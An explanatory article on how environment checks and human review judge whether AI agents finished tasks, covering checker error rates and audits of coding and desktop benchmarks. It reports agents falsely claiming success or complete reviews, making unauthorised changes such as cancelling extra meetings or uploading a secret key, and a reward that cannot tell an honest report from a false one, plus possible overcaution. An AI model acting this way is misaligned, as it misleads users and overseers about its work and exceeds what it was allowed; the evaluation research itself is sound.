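# Environment feedback and human preference review as judges of AI agents' task completion

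## What is being judged when an agent says a task is done?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions through tools and reading the results. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands, and a customer-service agent looks up bookings and issues refunds. Once the agent stops, someone has to decide whether it did the job, using environment feedback, human preference review, or both. Environment feedback is observable evidence from the system the agent acted on, such as test results, build outcomes, responses from other programs, files, and database rows. Human preference review is a person's judgement that a result is good, acceptable, or better than another result. Neither can replace the other, because software that passes every test can still be ugly or confusing, and an attractive page can have a button that doesn't work.

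### Trajectory, final state and report

In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, an agent receives an observation from its environment at each step and responds with an action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) define a trajectory segment as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action that followed it. For a language-model agent, an observation may be the text of a file or an error message, and an action may be a command or a mouse click. The trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's messages, its actions and the observations it received.

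The final state is the condition of the environment when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that a test always covers both the model and the software that supplies its inputs and carries out its tool calls, since that software affects the result too. Because a model's output varies from run to run, a verdict on one run applies only to that run.

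The last message of a run is usually the agent's report to the user. This report is part of the trajectory, but it may not match the rest of it. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such mismatches from a model's internal activity, reduces the comparison to two yes/no judgements. Let $\phi_{\rm exec}$ be 1 if the trajectory shows a completed task, and let $\phi_{\rm report}$ be 1 if the report presents the task as complete. Each is 0 otherwise. The report is unfaithful when $\phi_{\rm report} > \phi_{\rm exec}$. An agent that fails and admits it counts as faithful, since both values are 0.

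Unfaithful reports are common in some settings. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, each small enough for the model to hold in full, and compared the final report with the record of what the agent had opened. Even one distinctive line from a file was enough for the file to count as opened. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The prompt had asked them to explain how they scoped the work, but in 80.4% of the incomplete runs the report misled the user, mostly by claiming a complete review and otherwise by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

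That experiment concerns effort, while *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looks at results. It compares what agents told simulated customers with the state of the company's records. Agents claimed to have completed an action in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. The share fell to 3% in a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Only one setting allowed this check, so it may not be the cause of the drop.

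These percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. Advani's collection held 9,876 runs, most of them successful, and the 616 false claims of success make up about 6% of the total. How much a report tells a user depends on how much more likely it is after a success than after a failure. If every successful airline run ends with a claim of success, that claim is at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as likely after a success as after a failure, so it should little more than double the odds that the agent did the task. In telecom the factor is up to 33, which makes the claim strong evidence. In AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks run here with older models such as GPT-4-Turbo, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they declared a status, and the factor drops to about 1.3. A user who has only the report usually can't tell which of these situations applies.

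Developers' complaints show the same problem in real use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against the agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of these episodes declined. The count excludes false reports that no developer noticed.

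Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports much lower figures. Mythos 5.1's final account contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of training episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 in the same environments. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and the percentages are of all episodes, including those where nothing went wrong and the model had nothing to misreport. The low rates are therefore compatible with the high ones, and the improvement between models looks real. But a user can infer little from these rates about whether a particular report is accurate, so a verdict on the task has to rest on other evidence.

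### The source of a verdict

In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads finished runs, divides them into parts and labels each part by the kind of evidence its result depends on. The label is "environment" when the evidence is test output, a build result, the existence of a file or a program's behavior when it runs. It is "human" when the result fundamentally depends on someone's preference, and "unknown" when there is no explicit signal. The judge source of a verdict is the kind of evidence it mainly rests on, whether environment, human or none.

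To turn environment feedback into a verdict, someone has to write a checker. This program, which many papers call a verifier, reads the test output or queries the database and returns a pass or a fail. A language model can also give the verdict, in which case it is called a model judge.

Liu and colleagues record a task's outcome separately from its judge source, the kind of evidence that supports the outcome. If a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and the agent answers 2 without a calculator, the outcome is a success with no judge source, because the answer is obvious. If an agent runs tests and they pass, but it is unclear whether the tests cover the whole goal, the judge source is the environment and the outcome may still be uncertain. An uncertain label means that the available evidence establishes neither success nor failure, not that the goal is subjective. If a designer looks at a logo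 and approves it, the outcome is a success with a human judge source.

Recording the source of each success is useful because without it, readers can't tell which successes have been checked, such as a refund that appears in the ledger, and which haven't, such as a colour scheme that no one has looked at.

### Right answers, acceptable answers and taste

The evidence that can show whether an agent met a goal depends partly on what counts as meeting it. Some goals have a fixed right answer. One of Anthropic's examples is a company's third-quarter revenue, where a program can compare the agent's figure with the true one.

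Other goals have many acceptable answers. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects real bug reports and feature requests, each paired with the change that the project's developers eventually accepted. These changes touch 32.8 lines of code on average, and a model can solve the same problem just as well with quite different code. Comparing the model's code with the developers' would therefore fail a good deal of sound work. Tests avoid this by checking behaviour that any acceptable fix should share. Having many good answers is therefore not a reason to use a human judge, as long as someone can state what those answers have in common.

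When a task is a matter of taste, no one can fully state in advance what counts as done. A client who wants an elegant page may recognise elegance on sight but be unable to specify it, and another client may find the same page cold. A program could still score the page's similarity to one the client admires. When deciding which kinds of work suit automatic checking, Liu and colleagues do not count such approximate scores as strong verification. This seems right, because the score would be objective but would measure resemblance rather than elegance.

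The boundary is less clear in practice. Anthropic notes that "comprehensive" means one thing for a market scan and another for a scientific report, and that experts can disagree about whether a piece of research qualifies. Its rule of thumb is that a good test task is one on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. Experts may disagree because the instructions are vague, which rewriting can fix. They may also want different things, in which case clearer instructions only establish whose preference counts.

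Some tasks have a fixed right answer that can't be checked when the agent finishes. If an agent forecasts how many of a shop's customers will leave next year, neither a checker nor a reviewer can supply the correct number until the year is over.

### How the two judges came into use

Researchers adopted human preference review and environment feedback for different reasons. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents toward goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent to score well on it. Their experiments with human feedback each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Six years later, Jimenez and colleagues chose programming for SWE-bench because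 programs are comparatively easy to check. They collected 2,294 problems from twelve Python projects, each with at least one failing test that the accepted change had made pass, and scored models by running the tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version, Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from 40% to more than 80% within one year.

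The same verdicts can produce very different benchmark scores, depending on whether an agent has to succeed once or every time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough, and the second for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time.

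In training, the verdict becomes the reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes preference tuning, which teaches a model taste using a judge learned from human choices, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the judge is a program such as a unit test. Wrong verdicts do more harm in training than on a benchmark. A false acceptance, meaning a verdict of success on work that does not meet the goal, slightly inflates a benchmark score, but in training it teaches the agent to do the same again. A false rejection, meaning a verdict of failure on work that does meet the goal, discourages something the user would have wanted.

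Verdicts also determine which past runs an agent should learn from, even when no one retrains the model. The system that Liu and colleagues built keeps a library of "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that later runs can consult. It can change the library only after a successful piece of work that produced something reusable, and it keeps failed and uncertain work on file for diagnosis. The evidence that this filter helps is mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 51.7% with no library and 52.8% with the filtered one. It scored 47.6% with a simpler method that turned completed runs into skills without the same analysis. GPT-5.2 scored 53.7% with both methods. The methods also differ in more than the filter, so these scores don't isolate its effect.

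### A clinic's web page

Suppose a small medical clinic asks an agent to build a web page that looks trustworthy and has a working sign-up form for new patients. The agent writes the files, runs the build command, opens the page in a browser and changes the colours twice. In its closing message, it tells the clinic that the page is ready, the form works on any device and the design is clean and trustworthy.

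The request contains four goals:

- the page builds without errors;
- the form stores a record when a patient submits it;
- the page works on a phone;
- the page looks trustworthy.

The clinic's manager now has the message, the page, and a database that may contain a test patient. If the agent's software kept a log, the manager also has a trajectory of perhaps a hundred steps, but is unlikely to read it.

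## How does environment feedback settle a task?

The quickest evidence about the clinic's page is the result of the build command. If the build fails, the page isn't ready, even if the agent reported that it was. A successful build shows that the code compiles and the build tools can turn it into a page, but not that the form stores a patient's details. To check that, someone has to submit the form and look for the new row in the database.

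A checker can settle only the goals whose results appear in the evidence it reads. Checkers read different evidence, so each form of environment feedback covers a different part of a task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026), which describes a system that writes checkers automatically, lists what the checkers of several benchmarks receive. SWE-bench Verified's checker receives the project's code with the agent's change in place, and Terminal-Bench 4.0's receives the files on the machine at the end of the run. For τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the checker receives the messages and the database before and after the run.

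### Builds and tests

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a build that passed even though the task was incomplete. An agent had to add a dropdown for choosing a domain. It changed one form and the server code, the build passed, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text fields. The build passed because the code was valid, and the compiler had no way to check whether the agent had changed every control the user wanted changed.

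Tests provide more evidence because they run the code and compare its behaviour with an expected result. SWE-bench uses two groups of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) defines by the golden patch, the human-written change that the project accepted. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the golden patch is applied and pass afterwards, while pass-to-pass tests pass both times. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. When it finishes, the benchmark runs both groups on the changed code, and the change counts as resolving the issue only if every test passes.

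Neither group of tests would be enough alone. An agent that changes nothing passes every test in $P$ and fails every test in $F$. An agent that fixes a crash by deleting a safeguard may pass every test in $F$, but it will fail any test in $P$ that depends on the safeguard. The rule gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that produces no valid patch all count as the same failure.

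One of OpenAI's examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function for reading formulas crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test gives the function that text and checks that it returns the matching algebraic expression.

Because the same test failed on the old code, a pass is good evidence that the agent's change made the difference. But the test covers only one formula, and a careless repair that handled only that formula would pass too. Pass-to-pass tests have a similar limit, since they protect only behaviour that the project's developers had already thought to test. Passing tests also can't show that the work reached the user. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a new branch of the main project and reported "Done". The pull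 request the user wanted updated was based on a different branch, in a contributor's own copy of the project.

### The final state of a machine

Command-line tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a data file rarely come with a project's own tests, so benchmark builders write checks on the state the agent leaves behind. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that can be recreated for each run. In *Terminal-World* (2026), the checker runs in the same container after the agent has finished and does not use the agent's messages or commands. The checker can open files, run programs or send a request to a local server. Two agents that reach the same result by different commands therefore get the same verdict.

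Two trial runs catch the worst checkers. *FACET* (2026), a system that generates terminal tasks, keeps a task only if its checker rejects the untouched starting state and accepts a reference solution run in a clean container. *TerminalWorld* (2026) also requires every individual test to fail on the untouched machine, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit. But this rule excludes the terminal equivalent of pass-to-pass tests, such as a test that an existing file is still intact, because they pass at the start.

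In desktop and web applications, the state that determines success may differ from what is on the screen. In one *ComponentBench* (2026) task, the agent must filter a table of invoices to late payments in euros. The filter takes effect only after the agent presses Apply, and the checker reads the committed state, so choosing the right options is not enough. The task's author also lists near misses that must fail, such as applying the same filter to the neighbouring table of orders.

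*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) applies final-state checks to much longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, and the checker scores all of them against the final state, in no fixed order. Wherever possible, a checkpoint is a program that examines files or application data. A language model judges what programs can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

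The best configuration in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that all fall short, but full completion is the relevant measure for deciding whether a particular task is done, since an expense claim with the wrong account code may come back unpaid even if every other field is right.

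### API responses and database records

Many agents act through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Each request brings a response, often with a code for success or error. A success code shows that the receiving system accepted the request, but not that the request was the right one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a valid request can still leave the work undone or done badly: the agent may name the wrong customer, skip a confirmation that company policy requires, or make an extra change.

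One study's benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. The study sorted the failed runs of 14 models by the main fault visible in the record. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures involved tool errors, unmet preconditions or fruitless lookups from which the agent never recovered. In another 10.3%, the agent's change went through but left the records wrong. Error responses are worth reading because they accompany most failures. Success responses are weaker evidence, because a run without errors can still leave the records wrong.

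An environment's response does not always show whether a task is complete. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) distinguishes an action, its actual effect and what the agent observes, because a reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change happened. If a refund request times out and the agent sends it again, the customer may get the money twice. Even a clear reply may confirm only that a submission was received. In *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), where agents control a simulated robot, one agent submitted an inspection report, got an acknowledgment and declared the task complete, although the report lacked the structural facts that the task required.

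*τ-bench* (2024), an early benchmark for customer-service agents, judges a task by checking the records in the database after the agent's run. The task writer lists the correct changes, and running them on a fresh copy of the database produces a target state. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the agent succeeds if its run ends in a state equivalent to the target. In one τ-bench task, the agent must return one particular item from one order, refund it to one particular card, and change nothing else. It may look up anything and word its messages freely, because neither alters the database. However, its messages must include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, which the customer asked about.

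Li and colleagues express the verdict as a product of separate checks:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Each $c_i$ is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single missing, wrong or extra change fails the task. In 30 of the 507 tasks, the conditions include yes-or-no questions about the agent's final reply, such as whether it kept confidential information private.

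If the final database matches the expected one, the right records changed. This check doesn't measure the customer's experience along the way, so an agent that asked for the same order number five times gets the same verdict as one that asked once.

### Why the agent's text is not enough

Agents sometimes report actions they never took, so Zhang and colleagues give state priority over text whenever both bear on a requirement. Their checkers first compare the starting and final states, and use the trajectory only for things the state can't show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before a refund. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents' status reports during a task, similarly treats the reports as useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when software can read the state directly.

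A checker that examines only the final state can reward a false report. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to deliver audio clips through an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two runs, the agent made the same forbidden attempt, which the tool rejected. It admitted the failure in one run but claimed in the other to have delivered the clips. The checker examined only the final state and gave both runs full reward. In training, this reward would not favour the honest report over the false one. When an accurate report is part of the task, the checker has to compare the report with the final state.

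### Changes nobody asked for

A checker that looks only for the requested result will miss anything else the agent did. Comparing the whole database catches extra rows, but not an email the agent has already sent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such additions in 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of goal conditions and a set of changes the user has authorised. The checker replays every successful change from the trajectory on the starting state and tests whether the goal conditions are met. It counts any change outside the authorised set as a side effect. If an agent is asked to cancel one meeting and also cancels the rest of the series, it meets the goal but leaves a side effect.

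Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorised change. This figure overstates how often damage accompanies a real success, because in 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous and the correct response was a question. On those tasks, the goal counted as met automatically and any change counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks the figure was 4.1%, or about one successful run in 25, which is still a lot for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day.

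Deciding which changes are authorised takes judgement. For example, offices differ on whether an assistant who answers a customer's email may also add a note to the internal ticket. When three people outside the project reviewed a sample of changes, they reached a clear majority on 78 but not on some others. The majority agreed with the checker on 72 of those 78.

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports side effects separately from the task score. Its checks look for leaked passwords, damaged documents, loosened security settings and programs left running. One agent uploaded a code repository as instructed, but the upload included a secret key in one of the files. These checks find only the kinds of harm someone anticipated, whereas checking against an authorised set of changes flags every change outside it. That method takes more work, because someone has to specify what is permitted in each task.

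### Good lessons and wrong records

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning What to Change* how far the content of an agent's work and the state of its records can diverge. They studied a tutoring agent that keeps course files, a log of each student's activity, a profile of what the student has mastered, and reminders. The agent, built on Qwen3.8-27B, attempted each of 60 tasks three times. A second language model judged the teaching content, and a program checked the records and the order of the agent's steps.

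The content passed in 169 of the 180 runs, but only 92 runs passed on both content and records. The other 77 runs with good content failed because of what the agent did to the student's workspace or the order in which it did it. Of all 180 runs, 63 failed a required check on the state and 84 caused a forbidden side effect. Only 88 runs failed overall, so at least 59 had both faults.

In a typical case, a student asked for help with conditional probability and a handout for self-checking. The agent wrote an accurate handout, which got full marks. It then logged a learning event, and the software automatically updated the student's profile, although the student had submitted no work. A person reading the handout would have no reason to object. The error would matter later, when the tutor planned lessons around progress the student hadn't made.

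Logging an event is required after a student submits new work, wrong during an explanation, and a duplicate if the log already contains the attempt. A rule about individual tool calls would not reliably catch mistaken entries, so the checker needs the request, the starting state and the order of events. It takes a snapshot of the workspace before and after every tool call, so it also catches changes that the agent later reverses. It then replays the software's automatic rules to work out which changes they explain, so that the agent isn't blamed for them.

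Wang and colleagues then used these checks to train the model, with the reward

$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J).$$

$T$ is the share of required changes the agent made, $P$ is the share of ordering rules it followed, and $J$ is the content score, each between 0 and 1. $C$ is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change and 0 otherwise. One forbidden change therefore reduces the reward to zero, however good the lesson is. After training, 145 of 180 runs passed on both content and records. Failures of required state checks fell from 63 to 1, and runs with side effects fell from 84 to 18. The pass rate for content stayed at 93.9%.

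The agent improved mostly by leaving the profile alone when it only had to explain something. Passes on those runs rose from 13 in 30 to 30 in 30. Passes stayed at 12 in 30 on runs that called for a selective update after a student's mistake. In two small categories where the user had asked for a change to the profile or the reminders, passes fell from 6 in 6 to 4 in 6. These numbers are too small to establish that the agent had become overcautious, but overcaution is the error to expect from a reward that penalizes forbidden changes so severely.

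### When can the environment settle a task?

The environment can settle a task when the request fixes what counts as correct, the result is observable, the environment can return to a known starting state, and the checker accepts every correct solution. Bercovich (2026) gives similar conditions in *Good Benchmarks*, an essay based on the review of hundreds of tasks for Terminal-Bench. Bercovich requires each task to come with a program that is almost certain to detect errors and almost certain to accept correct work, and rejects any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun." The clinic's wish for a page that looks trustworthy would be rejected for the same reason.

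Like Anthropic, Bercovich imagines two experts to test whether a request is specific enough, but has each write a checker from the description alone. Any solution that passes one checker should pass the other. An example from OpenAI doesn't meet this standard. The issue was that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The fail-to-pass test required a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so an agent could make the setting work and still fail. Audits have found many more tests like this.

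Whether a requirement is observable depends on what evidence remains after the run. If a task requires the agent to read a policy before answering, but the checker receives only the final files, it can't verify that the agent did so. Zhang and colleagues instruct their system to declare such a requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute for it. This is sensible because a substitute would give a definite verdict on something other than the requirement.

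If the starting state is known, a checker can tell the agent's changes from earlier ones. A record of that state is enough to judge a single run, but a full reset also lets people repeat the run and try the checker on other solutions. *OSWORLD 2.0* runs its own copies of email, banking and chat services because live websites change their layouts, block automated visitors and keep a history of earlier runs. Most companies can't reset their live records, so they have to rely on snapshots and logs, or on a test copy that may differ from the real system.

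Accepting every correct solution is the hardest condition for a checker to meet. Bercovich observes that task authors often build a checker around their own solution and discover the alternatives only by watching agents try. He suggests adding hints to the instructions, including the method, to see whether an agent can then pass. If it still fails, the checker is worth re-examining.

Bercovich also wants checkers to grade only outcomes, except when checking the process prevents cheating. For example, an agent should be free to use any text editor. This rule suits a disposable container, where the agent's steps affect nobody else. It suits the tutoring and office tasks less well, because some steps are part of doing the job properly, such as asking a student about goals before writing a study plan or asking a customer for consent before a refund. The final state may look the same even if the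 agent skips them. The checker should therefore inspect the process where the user or a policy sets requirements for it, and otherwise let the agent choose how to work.

### How OSWorld 2.0 tests its checkers

A reference solution that passes shows only that the checker accepts one correct answer. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses a broader procedure. A coding agent first writes tests that run the scoring rules and try the expected solutions. Two people then independently complete the whole task and check that the instructions and environment provide everything needed, that the scoring reflects the intended result, and that the checkpoints are weighted sensibly. Finally, several leading agents attempt the task, and their runs reveal approaches that the author hadn't considered. The team revises a task after any disagreement and removes it if it remains ambiguous or impossible.

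The team audits its checks for two opposite errors. The first is giving credit for work that doesn't complete the task. To find these cases, the team uses manual review, adversarial tests written by coding agents and inspection of runs. For instance, one task asked for the shortest walking route, but its checker examined only the points along the way, so it would also have accepted a driving route. The second error is scoring correct work too low, perhaps because of a harmless formatting difference. In that case, the team loosens the check if it can list the acceptable answers, and otherwise tightens the instructions or drops the task.

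Some doubt remains even with this care. The team used a language model, with human verification, to label the runs of four agents. Between 31% and 43% of each agent's runs received a label for a plausible mismatch between the intended state and the state that the environment or the scoring recorded. The label is broad and includes expired sessions and missing files, so these percentages are not rates of wrong verdicts. Still, when a long desktop task gets a failing score, someone may need to check the run before attributing the failure to the agent.

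## How often is the environment's verdict wrong?

OSWorld 2.0 audits for two errors that any checker can make. Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that the checker passes, and $b$ the false rejection rate, the share of correct results that it fails. How far to trust a pass depends on both rates and on how often the agent succeeds.

### From error rates to a pass rate

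Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate. A share $p$ of its runs are correct, and the checker passes $1-b$ of them. The remaining $1-p$ are wrong, and the checker passes $a$ of those. The reported pass rate is therefore

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

Suppose $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.20$. If an agent gets 60 of 100 runs right, the checker passes 48 of them, along with 4 of the 40 wrong ones. The reported rate is 0.52, and 92% of the passes are real. If the agent gets only 20 runs right, the checker passes 16 of them and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The reported rate is then 0.24, and only 67% of the passes are real. Failures behave in the opposite way, and become less trustworthy as the agent improves:

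| True success rate $p$ | Reported pass rate $q$ | Passes that are real | Failures that were correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 92% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 99% | 81% |

With these error rates, the benchmark overstates the success rate of agents that succeed less than a third of the time and understates it for better agents. At exactly one third, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct, although many individual verdicts are still wrong.

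Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can work back from the reported rate to the true one:

$$p = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

For a reported rate of 0.52, this gives 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. The checker also multiplies the true difference between agents by this divisor, so two agents that are 10 points apart will be 7 points apart on the leaderboard. If $a + b = 1$, wrong work passes as often as correct work, and the score contains no information about $p$.

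False acceptances also limit what an agent can gain from trying again. If a company reruns the weaker agent until the checker passes a result, and the runs are independent, 67% of the accepted results will be correct, however many attempts it allows. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on building a set of coding tasks, also distinguishes false rejections, which deny an agent credit, from false acceptances, which can cap the accuracy that repeated attempts reach.

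Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires work whose correctness is already known. For SWE-bench tasks, *Veritas* (Zhang et al.) uses the golden patch, an empty patch, and the golden patch with one of its added lines removed. The clinic's developer could similarly run the form check on a form that works, one that stores nothing, and one that loses the phone number. Deliberate mistakes are quick to make, but they may be easier to catch than an agent's own, in which case the estimate of $a$ will be too low.

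### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, and the screening discarded 68.3% of them. The final 500 tasks came from the rest.

SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

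In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one implementation. One request was for Pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the request. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests can check its behaviour.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. For example, the developers of SymPy fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so an agent can do exactly what the user asked and still fail. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

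OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged among the benchmark's 731 public tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the remaining 445 tasks, so more tasks may be broken.

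Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The false rejection rate differs from the share of broken tasks because a broken task can still accept some correct solutions. For example, a test that requires one function name rejects only the correct solutions that use a different name. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault, and their tests check so little that incomplete work can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

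Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires judging individual runs. Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, did this in May 2026 and reported 8% false acceptances and 25% false rejections for SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives slightly more exact figures, 8.5% and 24%. According to the article, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each change solved the problem. For DeepSWE's own checkers, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and its model judge can be wrong too. But the direction of its result agrees with OpenAI's audits, and the figures for SWE-Bench Pro are close to the rates in the worked example.

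### Why did METR find so few false rejections?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a much lower figure for SWE-bench Verified. Its main study asked whether project maintainers would merge code that had passed the tests. In a small additional check, maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue (3.7%).

This check is too small for a precise estimate. Even in a random sample of 27 issues, one case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. These issues weren't a random sample, since METR took the patches from a pilot and a later check.

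The larger difference is in which tasks the two organisations counted. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and one reason for repeated failure is a test that rejects correct work. The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the tasks OpenAI audited but 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is still more than the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

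OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests would reject some correct solutions, while METR counted issues on which the tests had rejected a specific good patch. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong, and this was probably common in METR's sample because its agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, made more real mistakes than current ones. In the table above, with the same checker, correct work makes up 25% of failures for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and 81% for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

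*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tested directly whether unfair tests are concentrated in unsolved tasks. It audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two language models examined each condition that the tests imposed on a fix. If either model flagged a condition as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the request but differed from the original fix in the disputed detail. The condition counted as faulty only if the tests rejected one of these alternatives.

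In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct work, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models that audited the tests did not see these success rates.

Deciding whether an alternative fix is a reasonable reading of the request still takes judgement, and here models made the decision. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without seeing the verdicts, and for 33 of them both agreed that the request left the detail open. The repairs provide stronger evidence. After the team added the missing requirement to a task's description, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On one task, a single added sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven. A second round of attempts on unchanged tasks brought no improvement.

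### Wrong work that passes

False acceptances are harder to notice than false rejections because a pass, unlike a failure, usually gives people no reason to inspect the test. This may partly explain why 24 of the 28 checker defects found in an audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* caused false rejections and only two caused false acceptances.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false acceptances among patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They wrote additional tests aimed at code that the existing tests didn't reach and at plausible but wrong patches. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

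That one in five is the share of passes that are wrong, while $a$ is the share of wrong work that passes. A good agent has fewer wrong patches than passes, so its $a$ is higher than its share of wrong passes. If the stronger tests are right about every patch and the old tests never rejected correct work, the top agent was wrong on 37.8% of all tasks and passed the old tests with wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, so the old tests accepted about 44% of its wrong patches. The rate is higher if the old tests also rejected some correct patches, because the agent was then wrong less often. It is lower if the stronger tests reject some correct patches.

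The SWE-Gym audit also found that 26.1% of the 1,854 different patches that passed on audited tasks were wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a short program showed that it had broken something that worked before. This rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing. For another 37.3% of the patches, the models did not agree that the patch was correct.

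### Passes that agents did not earn

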